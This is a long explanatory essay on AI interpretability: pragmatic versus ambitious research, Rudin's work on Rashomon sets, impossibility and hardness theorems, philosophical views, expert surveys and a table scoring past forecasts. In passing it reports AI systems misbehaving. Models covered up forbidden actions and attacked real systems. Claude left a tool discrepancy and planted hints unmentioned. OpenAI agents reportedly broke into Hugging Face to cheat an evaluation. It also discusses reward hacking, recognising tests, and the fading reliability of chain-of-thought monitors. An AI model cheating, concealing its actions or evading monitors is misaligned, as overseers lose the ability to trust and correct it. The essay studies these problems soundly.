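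Nanda's team had already published its negative results on sparse autoencoders. On 1 December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would try to solve problems directly instead of aiming for complete understanding. It would choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as making a model unable to tell that it is being tested, and then a proxy task on today's models. Exploration was still welcome, but Nanda said researchers should stop after about two weeks and find an objective check on whether they had learned anything. He thought his team had spent half of 2024 improving a score for autoencoders that gave it little useful information, and had learned what autoencoders were good for only when it tried to use them.

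Anthropic's team, which had done more than any other for the ambitious programme, made a similar move a year later. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team's main focus had historically been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". The team now gave priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was a growing need to investigate misbehaviour: Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. Another was that chains of thought were becoming less informative, so monitors would have to rely more on activations.

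Anthropic already uses monitors in production that are based on methods for turning activations into text. This was quick progress, since in May it still considered its autoencoders impractical for large-scale monitoring. They write hundreds of tokens for every activation they read, and even one conversation becomes unmanageable beyond about ten thousand tokens. But Lindsey also reported that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Anthropic does not mention this limitation on its interpretability web page, where it claims that its team can understand models' inner workings in plain language.

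Two leading teams changed their plans because they judged that other work would do more for safety in the near term. Their judgment about priorities does not prove that complete explanation is impossible, though it comes from people who had worked toward that goal for years.

### The case for carrying on

Others still pursue the original aim. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on the programme, and lists Chris Olah and Leo Gao among them. Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, answered the pragmatists in December 2025 with the essay "An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability".

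Gao compared the two approaches to two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and infer what happened, or use a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and often reveals that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thought this difference would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is pretending to be. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works have some idea of when it will stop working, whereas a trick that only seems to work on today's models may fail on future ones without warning.

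Gao also denied that the ambitious programme lacks a way to measure progress, arguing that researchers can score a circuit's faithfulness and count its parts. The circuits had become smaller and more faithful. One objection is that these were circuits for closing quotation marks and brackets, in models too expensive to train at the size people use.

The history of chain of thought supports his point about future models. It was the easiest and most practical way for researchers to see how a model reasoned, but within a year and a half of the joint statement, two leading companies were reporting that their newest models revealed less through it. Subtracting a direction from the activations, or asking an oracle, may also become less informative. Relying on ordinary tests has practical risks too, which Goodfire illustrates with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. The new version flattered users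 and encouraged impulsive decisions, but OpenAI's own tests missed this, and the company learned of it from complaints.

The two programmes also depend on each other more than the argument between them suggests. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The natural language autoencoder indicated that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. Since such explanations are often wrong in their details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this one with an attribution graph, the method developed for tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph showed that features for a number ending in 91 were already active while Claude was reading the question, and that they were more strongly connected to the final answer than the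 tool's 492 was.

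## Theoretical arguments about whether opacity can be removed

Nanda and Gao disagree about which research will succeed. Others have argued from general principles that the outcome is already fixed, either because an accurate model has to be opaque or because nobody ever needed an opaque one.

### Whether accuracy requires opacity

Breiman's grades for decision trees and random forests described a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy that many people came to treat as a law. The argument is that the processes behind ozone levels or loan defaults are complicated, so a model simple enough for a person to understand must leave something out and predict worse. DARPA included a chart of this trade-off when it invited proposals for its explainable AI programme.

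Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, replied that the chart contained no data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her best-known example is COMPAS, the secret program that scored Eric Loomis, which uses more than 130 pieces of information about a person. A program called CORELS found three rules that predict arrest within two years about as well as COMPAS does on records from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences.

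This is strong evidence against COMPAS but weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if the company published it. Her work on New York's power grid is more relevant. On a fixed set of records, the methods her team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. But engineers could read the simple models and noticed errors in the data. Correcting those errors improved accuracy more than any change of method had.

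Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available. Breiman had used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with similar accuracy, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

| Group | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment, new job | 18 | 7 |
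| Missed a payment, old job | 13 | 12 |
| No missed payment, new job | 12 | 13 |
| No missed payment, old job | 5 | 20 |

A model predicts "default" or "repay" for each group, so there are 16 possible models. The best one predicts default for anyone who has missed a payment and is right 18 + 13 + 13 + 20 = 64 times. Predicting default for people with either problem is right 63 times, as is predicting it only for people with both. A model that uses only the job is right 62 times. If the bank accepts any model within two correct predictions of the best, its Rashomon set contains these four models, two of which use only one fact about the borrower.

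The set is this large because people in the middle two groups default about half the time, so different rules fit the records almost equally well. If the outcomes had no noise, and people defaulted exactly when they had one problem but not both, one model would be right 100 times, the next best 75 times, and no rule that used a single fact would be right more than 50 times.

A large Rashomon set doesn't automatically contain a readable model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which it must. Roughly, the set must include a whole neighbourhood of complicated functions, and simple functions must be able to approximate the complicated ones closely. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview by Scallan (2026), Rudin said she had turned to proofs because people find them harder to argue with than experiments. The proofs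 apply only where their assumptions hold, and Rudin has said where those assumptions fail.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, separates noisy problems, such as predicting crime or manhole fires, from problems in which the input determines the answer, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. She puts vision and language in the second class and accepts that enormously complex networks dominate there. Language doesn't fit this division well, because the next word of a text is often uncertain and larger models still predict it better. The more likely obstacle for language is the other assumption, that simple functions can approximate complex ones, because nobody has found a class of simple functions that comes close to a large language model.

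Rudin's 2018 paper offers a compromise for images. Her group built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures. For example, a network might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The comparisons determine the label, which answers much of the decision claim. But ordinary layers still compute how similar two throats are, so the procedure claim still applies to those layers.

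Choosing a readable model is also different from explaining one that has already been chosen. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that the second task generally brings a trade-off. A bank that wants to predict defaults can choose among many rules, because defaults are noisy. If it wants to reproduce one particular network's prediction for each borrower, that noise is gone, because the network always gives the same output for the same input. People who study frontier models nearly always face this second task.

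Rudin went further in 2018 and said that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make it unnecessary. This is a good argument against explanations that use a simpler model to imitate the black box. ProPublica's journalists fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, and their model used race, but COMPAS itself may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Rudin's argument is weaker against explanations taken from a network's own parts. Nanda's account of addition as rotation leaves out most of the network's numbers, but the parts it describes still perform the addition.

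Accuracy doesn't always require opacity, and it may not require any for many of the decisions that first worried lawmakers, such as loans and bail. Language models do currently involve a trade-off between accuracy and transparency. OpenAI's sparse models require far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, although new methods could change this.

### Whether large networks are too complex

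Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a different case for lasting opacity in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argued that large networks are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from many interacting parts, and that such systems are hard to explain part by part. In their view, mechanistic interpretability rests on "a flawed foundational assumption", and researchers should start from the whole system, much as weather forecasters work with fronts and pressure instead of single molecules.

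They also wrote that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. That was too strong even in May 2025, two months after Lindsey and colleagues showed Claude choosing a rhyme in advance. That summer, Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the number of success stories was "rising fast", though as a researcher in the field he had a stake in saying so.

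Biologists explain cells by their parts, which counts against the premise that complex systems can't be explained this way. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts within each subsystem affect one another much more strongly than they affect the rest. Whether this is true of a language model is an empirical question, and so far the evidence is mixed. Six neurons in Llama can handle the word after "an" with little contribution from other components, but GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when other heads are disabled, which makes it harder to isolate what each part does.

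A forum post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, reaches a similar conclusion using the idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if the only way to find its result is to run it. The post considers it plausible that an advanced AI acting in the world would be irreducible, but gives cruder models of the whole system a realistic chance of making reliable, limited predictions. Running a chatbot on one prompt is easy and requires no theory, but people want some assurance about the prompts they haven't tried, and a crude model that predicted those results correctly would be useful.

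In 2019 the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording asked what it would mean to understand a neural network. They observed that a programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about many objects. The training may therefore have a short description even if the trained network does not. They suggested that neuroscientists, too, might do better to look for the brain's learning rules than to try to explain what all its connections do.

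The claim that no complete account of a large network will be short is probably right, because a network that can name hundreds of kinds of bird contains facts about each of them. But people could still understand a long account in parts, as they understand an encyclopaedia one entry at a time. The short program that trains a network is also less informative than it seems, because it leaves out the training data. Someone who knows every line of it still can't say whether a driving network trained with it will steer by the grass verge.

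### What the theorems prove

A theorem ought to be harder to dispute than an analogy, but it's easy to take one for more than it is. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that give each input a score for its share in an answer. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores for an input x add up to

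f(x) − average of f over a baseline,

where f is the model's output and the baseline is a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a very widely used method based on a rule for sharing out winnings among the players of a game.

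A model with one input shows the problem. Suppose the baseline is three loan applicants who earn £10,000, £30,000 and £50,000, and the middle one wants an explanation. Model A scores them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and model B scores them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Both sets of scores average 0.5, so the explanation attributes 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to income in each case. The applicant gets the same explanation from both models, even though they should try to earn more under model A and less under model B.

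Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour a user might want to tell apart, as long as the models are flexible enough, which ordinary neural networks are. Someone who relies only on the scores therefore can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss. That is a guarantee about all possible models, and the networks people actually train might be better behaved. So the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to infer from the scores whether raising an input would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images nothing did. (The image test was harsh, since it treated each pixel as a separate input, and one pixel seldom matters much.)

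The same paper describes several ways to avoid the problem. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and a gradient correctly describes the effects of very small changes. The best option is for a user to change the input and run the model again, which the Court of Justice also suggested for credit scores. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, but that scores for groups of inputs can succeed. These results limit what people can learn about a network from one kind of summary, but not what they can learn about it in other ways.

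Equally good models can also rely on different inputs, as the bank's four rules did. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order all at once. In their example, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times, and income is the main factor about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Averaging over 25 or more retrained models nearly removes the problem but leaves some inputs tied. An unstable ranking shouldn't be read as a fact about lending, but because each retraining produces a different model, it may still be perfectly accurate for the one that refused somebody a loan.

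*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) also applies Breiman's term to rival circuits. Finding even one circuit may take an impractical amount of computing. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the problem of finding a circuit, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the output of a plain layered network. They proved that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. If P and NP differ, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case of these versions in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Keeping the network shallow doesn't make the problem easier, and many versions stay hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

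Trying every possibility is certainly hopeless. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but 60 neurons have more than a billion billion subsets.

However, a hardness proof concerns the worst network anyone could construct, and training produces networks of a special sort. Training is itself an example of a problem that is hard in the worst case but can be manageable in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recalls a 1992 theorem that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron has weights that classify a given list of examples correctly. Twenty years later, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet, a vastly larger network, in under a week. They needed weights that worked well rather than perfectly, and their photographs had not been chosen to make training hard. Finding the best short list of rules is also hard in the worst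 case, yet CORELS found the best list for the Broward County records in under a minute.

Adolfi and colleagues expected this objection and answer that researchers know too little about real networks to say what would make them easier, and that experiments keep finding circuits that conflict with one another or don't behave like the model. But those failures could have other causes, such as a network having several circuits for one task.

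Finding a circuit is also easier if it is allowed to contain neurons it doesn't need. Suppose a researcher removes 1,000 neurons one by one in a fixed order. The circuit works at the start and fails at the end, so it must break at some step. The researcher can find such a step in about ten tests by checking the halfway point and repeatedly halving the range that remains. The circuit just before that step works and contains one neuron it certainly needs, but it may also contain hundreds it doesn't.

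Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, got stronger guarantees by using software that checks networks mathematically. For several small image networks, they found circuits that provably stay close to the full network's output for every picture within a small distance of the chosen ones. Circuits found by the usual sampling could fail after a tiny change to the picture. The paper also shows that a circuit can break when any single part is removed and still not be the smallest that works. In its example, three parts compute y, x and x, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two x's cancel, so the output is y. Removing one part breaks the circuit, but removing both x's leaves it working. Nobody has guarantees of this kind for a frontier model, and the hardness results are a reason to doubt that they will be easy to compute.

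### Which kind of understanding, and who needs it

Philosophers have mostly asked what sort of knowledge is missing. In 2020 Kathleen Creel distinguished three levels of transparency in a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Someone can have some of these without the others. For example, an engineer with the weights and a log of every activation knows a great deal about one run of a language model but may have no idea what algorithm it has learned. A list like this makes it easier to meet Lipton's demand that people say what they mean by "interpretable".

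In "Against Interpretability", published the same year, Maya Krishnan doubted that interpretability was the right thing to demand. She argued that people want it as a means to something else, such as justified beliefs or decisions that don't discriminate, and that there are often other ways to get those. For example, one can check a lending model for discrimination by comparing its decisions across groups. Beisbart's example for justified belief is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind network that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. A large share of the predictions that people have compared with data are highly accurate, and Beisbart writes that it seems fair to say this record justifies believing the network's next prediction.

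Krishnan's argument is convincing when a model has a track record and the next case resembles earlier ones. It is much less convincing for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because people then doubt the record too. Caraker's lender and Caruana's hospital would also have struggled to know which comparison to make before somebody had examined the model.

In the 2021 paper that criticised Humphreys, Beisbart argues that a method is opaque to the extent that it is difficult for people to know and understand how its results come about. Opacity then comes in degrees, and better tools can reduce it without ever removing it. This fits the history of neural networks better than a strict division between what can and cannot be understood. Attribution graphs, for example, made some individual answers much easier to explain, but not the whole model. The drawback for policy is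 that a regulator who is told a network is difficult to understand still has to ask how difficult, and for whom.

### Whether people can learn what a network knows

Hod Lipson compared explaining a network to explaining Shakespeare to a dog. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and their colleagues tested a version of this claim about the limits of human understanding, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They looked for directions in its activations that distinguished its chosen line of play from worse ones. They kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. Then they turned the concepts these directions represented into puzzles, without trying to put them into words.

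Four leading grandmasters tried to solve a set of chess positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in other positions, and then tried a new set. All four did better on the new set. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the grandmasters' comments suggested some explicit grasp of the ideas, though it was hard to judge how complete that grasp was.

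Lipson's comparison is therefore too pessimistic about at least part of AlphaZero's knowledge. But the experiment tested only four players, all among the best in the world, and practice might account for some of their improvement. The researchers also discarded every concept that another network couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond what people can learn. A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move after seeing similar ones may not be able to explain it to anyone else.

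That last point is more serious in science than in chess. Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't follow, which he calls the "dystopia of future science". Wengenmayr writes in *Artificial Inspiration* that in physics a black box undermines the whole purpose of understanding a system. Amodei had similarly noticed that AI's predictions about DNA and proteins often give people no insight, though he thought interpretability had begun to help. Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow. Kim's puzzles are one attempt at this, but physics has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and a physicist who could use a result but not explain it to colleagues would probably not be satisfied.

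## Surveys, dated forecasts and how past claims have scored

Krenn predicted physics that people won't be able to follow but gave no date, and most other predictions about opacity have no date either. A few do, so readers can eventually check whether they were right.

### What AI researchers expected of 2028

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports one set of dated forecasts, from a survey that ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, about a year before the first reasoning models. The 2,778 respondents, 15 percent of the people contacted, had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. Each person got only some of the questions, and 912 answered the one about opacity.

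The question concerned "typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028" and asked whether it would "be possible for users to know the true reasons" for a particular choice. For the reasons to count as true, the AI had to explain its internal decision-making correctly and in a way that humans can understand. The decision itself could be wrong. In the journal version, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave the full breakdown:

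| Answer | Probability | Share of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 5% |

If each answer stands for the middle of its range, the average researcher put the chance at about 36 percent.

This test is hard because the explanation has to come from the AI and be available to ordinary users. Anthropic's researchers have traced some of Claude's answers, but with tools that its users don't have. Users can see only the model's own account, and in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually didn't mention the planted hints that had changed its answers. As of the end of 2026, with at least a year left, the pessimistic majority looks likely to be right.

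The median answer rose from "unlikely" for 2028 to "even chance" for 2043. The rise may partly reflect expected progress, but the 2043 question also had a lower standard. It was whether at least some leading systems would be trustworthy when they explain their actions, while the 2028 question was about typical ones. In the same group of questions, 69 percent thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would often behave in ways that surprise people.

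Wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Some researchers were asked to name the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The overall forecast was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022, so at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong by several years. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. If Eric Ho's guess about the size of the interpretability field is roughly right, few of them can have worked in it.

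Newer survey answers may exist. AlexChalk (2025) asked on a forum for more recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace replied that her team's 2024 results "should be out soon". The journal article that followed three months later covered only 2022 and 2023.

Interpretability researchers have been more willing to list what they can't do than to predict when they will be able to do it. In "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (January 2025), Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the field's methods needed better concepts and practical improvements. Researchers had no settled way to divide a network into parts, determine what each part does, or check their conclusions. It was also unclear how best to use the methods for purposes such as monitoring a model or predicting its behaviour, and there were social and political questions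 about how the research and the world affect each other.

The problems of method were still open nearly two years later. Cammarata and his critics disagree about what the parts are, and experiments on random networks have shown how easily a wrong description can look right. Two of the co-authors, Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey, have since announced that their teams were turning to more practical work. Although a list of open problems sets no deadlines, later readers can check which ones have been solved.

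### A target for 2027

The best-known date in the field comes from Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a goal rather than a forecast, since Amodei attached no odds to it and a company can sensibly aim for something it has a one-in-five chance of achieving.

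The essay gave a longer timeline. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). Quoting only the 2027 date makes him sound more confident than he was, though he also felt that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way".

The goal is hard to score. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins, which in early December 2026 leaves less than four weeks, or before it ends, which leaves nearly thirteen months. Judging "most" requires an agreed list of model problems, and there isn't one. Even a fair count might not reflect how serious the problems are. A tool that found ninety trivial faults out of a hundred, but missed the one that makes the model deceive people, would still meet the goal.

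By late 2026 researchers could detect some problems, mostly ones they already knew to look for, but this was still far from "most". Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. In a serious case that July, according to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

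Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before the retraining, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden. This comparison requires both versions of the model. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of them seem to hide the knowledge without removing it.

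Without the earlier version or the training data, the task is harder. In the auditing game that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated, agents still missed the planted fault in most attempts. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey was still writing that it was urgent to improve and evaluate tools that inspect activations, as well as to use them. A day earlier, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had described many monitoring techniques as new and "their efficacy and limits" as poorly understood. It also repeated a warning from May that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

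So Anthropic will almost certainly miss its goal on the strict reading, and has a great deal to do in 2027 to meet it on the loose one. Amodei's slower forecast could still prove right, but he also wanted interpretability to mature before the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could come as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, and interpretability matured in 2032, his forecast would be correct but interpretability would have matured too late.

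Nanda's best-known prediction has no date. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in September 2025, told listeners that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead", which suggests a probability above one half. Nanda's own words, quoted in the forum post *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, were slightly different. He did not "see a realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want, but he thought they could achieve a good deal more for safety if they were pragmatic. Without a deadline, each year that passes without such guarantees supports his prediction a little, but only a success could settle the matter.

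Prediction markets can supply dated, numerical forecasts if someone asks the right question. Nanda, Smith and their colleagues announced their team's new direction in a forum essay, which is displayed there with an estimate from one such market, Manifold. That market only estimates the chance that the essay will rank among the forum's top fifty posts of 2025, which it puts at 45 percent.

### How to score a forecast

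Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time, and likewise for their other percentages. A common way to score a single forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it turned out false. A lower score is better. If a claim is false, someone who was 90 percent confident in it scores 0.9², or 0.81, and someone who was 60 percent confident scores 0.36. If the claim is true, they score 0.01 and 0.16. Being 90 percent confident instead of 60 percent therefore improves the score by 0.15 if the claim is true, but worsens it by 0.45 if the claim is false.

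Suppose both people judge ten claims, each keeping the same confidence throughout, and six of the claims are true. The more confident person averages 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering "50 percent" every time. The other averages 0.24 and is perfectly calibrated, but their answers are barely more informative than a coin flip.

Somebody could score the survey this way after 2028. With the middle of each range as p, the researchers' average score would be about 0.20 if users still can't learn a system's true reasons, and about 0.49 if they can. One result would be weak evidence about calibration, because people who are 75 percent sure should be wrong a quarter of the time.

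Public statements about opacity can hardly ever be scored this way. Joel Dudley gave no probability when he admitted that he couldn't explain his medical program, and he was describing the present. Martin Casado told the Senate that the black box problem was solved. If a reader guessed that he was 95 percent sure, his penalty would be 0.90, but he might have been far less sure than he sounded, and the score depends entirely on that guess.

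The remaining, rougher method is to work out what would have to be true for the claim to hold and compare that with what researchers later found. Olah and colleagues made this fairly easy in 2020 by stating their claims about features and circuits in a form that others could test. Most speakers did not do this, so whoever assesses their claims has to choose a standard, and the verdict can depend on that choice.

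### Ten claims and how they turned out

A claim about the speaker's own time counts as right here if it was true when the speaker made it.

| Date | Claim | Object | Implied standard | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues: meaning lies in the space of activations, not in single neurons | Image networks | Neurons mean no more than random mixtures do | Neurons matched named concepts about five times as often | Too pessimistic |
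| October 2016 | Hod Lipson: at some point, explaining a network is like explaining Shakespeare to a dog | Neural networks in general | People can't grasp what the network has learned | Grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's ideas, but "some point" has no date | Untestable |
| April 2018 | House of Lords committee: thorough explanations are not yet possible | Decisions of deep networks | No method fully explains a decision | Several popular methods failed controlled tests that year | Right |
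| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues: people can understand features and circuits | Image networks | This holds for most of a network | Researchers rebuilt the curve circuit; Cammarata feels he mostly understands one retrained network | Still open |
| December 2023 | Martin Casado: the black box problem is solved | Language models | Someone can explain the reasoning behind an output | In 2025 a leading method gave insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried | Too optimistic |
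| May 2024 | Sam Altman: behaviour is extremely well characterised | OpenAI's models | Tests show how a model will behave in use | OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in a 2025 update | Too optimistic |
| April 2025 | Amodei: a goal of detecting most model problems by 2027 | Anthropic's models | Detection is reliable and covers most problems | Tools find some problems but often miss planted ones | Still open |
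| May 2025 | Hendrycks and Hiscott: years of effort have given no insight into AI behaviour | Mechanistic interpretability | No finding explains any behaviour | Researchers had already caught Claude planning a rhyme, and in 2026 traced its Russian replies to faulty data | Too pessimistic |
| July 2025 | Korbak and colleagues: the chance to monitor written reasoning is fragile | Reasoning models | Newer models may reveal less | Anthropic and OpenAI reported signs of this in 2026 | Right |
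| October 2026 | Cammarata: people can understand most neurons | Models of up to trillions of parameters | Descriptions hold for weak responses and unusual prompts too | Early tests are encouraging, but mostly on ordinary text | Still open |

Two of the five pessimistic claims have been scored a plain "right", but none of the five optimistic ones has. This doesn't show that pessimists have better judgment. A claim that something is not yet possible stays right until somebody does it, whereas the larger optimistic claims take years of work to confirm. Korbak and colleagues also hedged by writing that monitorability might decline, so they would not have been wrong if it hadn't. If they had stated a probability, readers would have known how worried to be, and the forecast would have earned more credit afterwards.

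A claim's scope seems to matter more to its accuracy than whether it is optimistic or pessimistic. Casado said the whole problem had gone, and Hendrycks and Hiscott said a whole field had produced no insight. Both claims were wrong because researchers had explained some things and not others. The Lords committee's claim was much narrower, and it held for years.

Some verdicts would change if the claims were read less strictly. If the 2020 claim means only that people can understand some circuits, it was right by 2021, when the team rebuilt the circuit that detects curves. If "explain" in the Lords report had meant identifying the part of a photograph that mattered most to the network's classification, Zeiler and Fergus had already done that in 2013 by covering parts of images with a grey square and measuring how the output changed.

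### Why the record misleads

Any collection of well-known quotations will make the field look more overconfident than it was, because people remember extreme claims such as Lipson's dog and "solved". Reporters have little reason to quote an expert who puts the chance at 35 percent. In the 2023 survey, only 31 percent of researchers chose either of the two extreme answers, and the rest chose something in between.

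Standards have also shifted, and not all in one direction. In 2021 Anthropic's researchers compared their work to that of a programmer who tries to "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code", a passage that testingthewaters quotes. (A binary is a program in the form that a machine runs, which people can barely read.) Four years later Amodei still hoped for a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, but his goal for 2027 in the same essay was only to detect most problems, which researchers could do without knowing the causes. Meeting that goal late in 2027 would be valuable, but it would fall short of what Anthropic set out to do in 2021.

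The standard for labeling single neurons has become stricter. In 2013, nine photographs with an obvious theme were enough for a label. Critics now want a description that also covers the neuron's weak responses and predicts its effect on the output, so a neuron that met the 2013 standard might fail today's.

The models have changed most, and this can distort a score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers can read 20 percent of the neurons in an early network of 10,000, and 90 percent of those in a later network of a million. The number of neurons they can't read has grown from 8,000 to 100,000, even though the percentage they can read has risen.

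| | Early network | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Readable share | 20% | 90% |
| Readable neurons | 2,000 | 900,000 |
| Unread neurons | 8,000 | 100,000 |

An optimist can truthfully report that the readable share has more than quadrupled. A pessimist can truthfully report that there are over twelve times as many unread neurons as before. In general, if a network has N neurons and people can read a share s of them, the number unread is

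U = N(1 − s)

In this example, the share of unread neurons falls from 80 to 10 percent, a factor of eight. The number of unread neurons rises if the network grows by more than that, and here it grows by a factor of 100.

The share of neurons explained is useful for learning what a typical neuron does, but the number left unexplained matters more to someone worried that some of them carry out a dangerous computation. That risk also depends on how those neurons are connected, which neither figure measures. For features, even the share is uncertain, because the total is a guess. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found about 3 percent of them at most.

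The growth of models also makes it harder to judge old forecasts fairly. Respondents to Grace's survey had to predict both how good explanations would be in 2028 and what sort of system would need explaining. If explanations are still inadequate in 2028, interpretability may have made little progress, or it may have made a lot while models became harder to explain. Forecasters could separate the two by fixing the model as well as the date, for instance by predicting how much of GPT-2 small people will be able to explain by 2028. That model hasn't changed since 2019, so any improvement would have to come from better methods. But hardly anyone outside the field would care about the result, because people worry about the new models.
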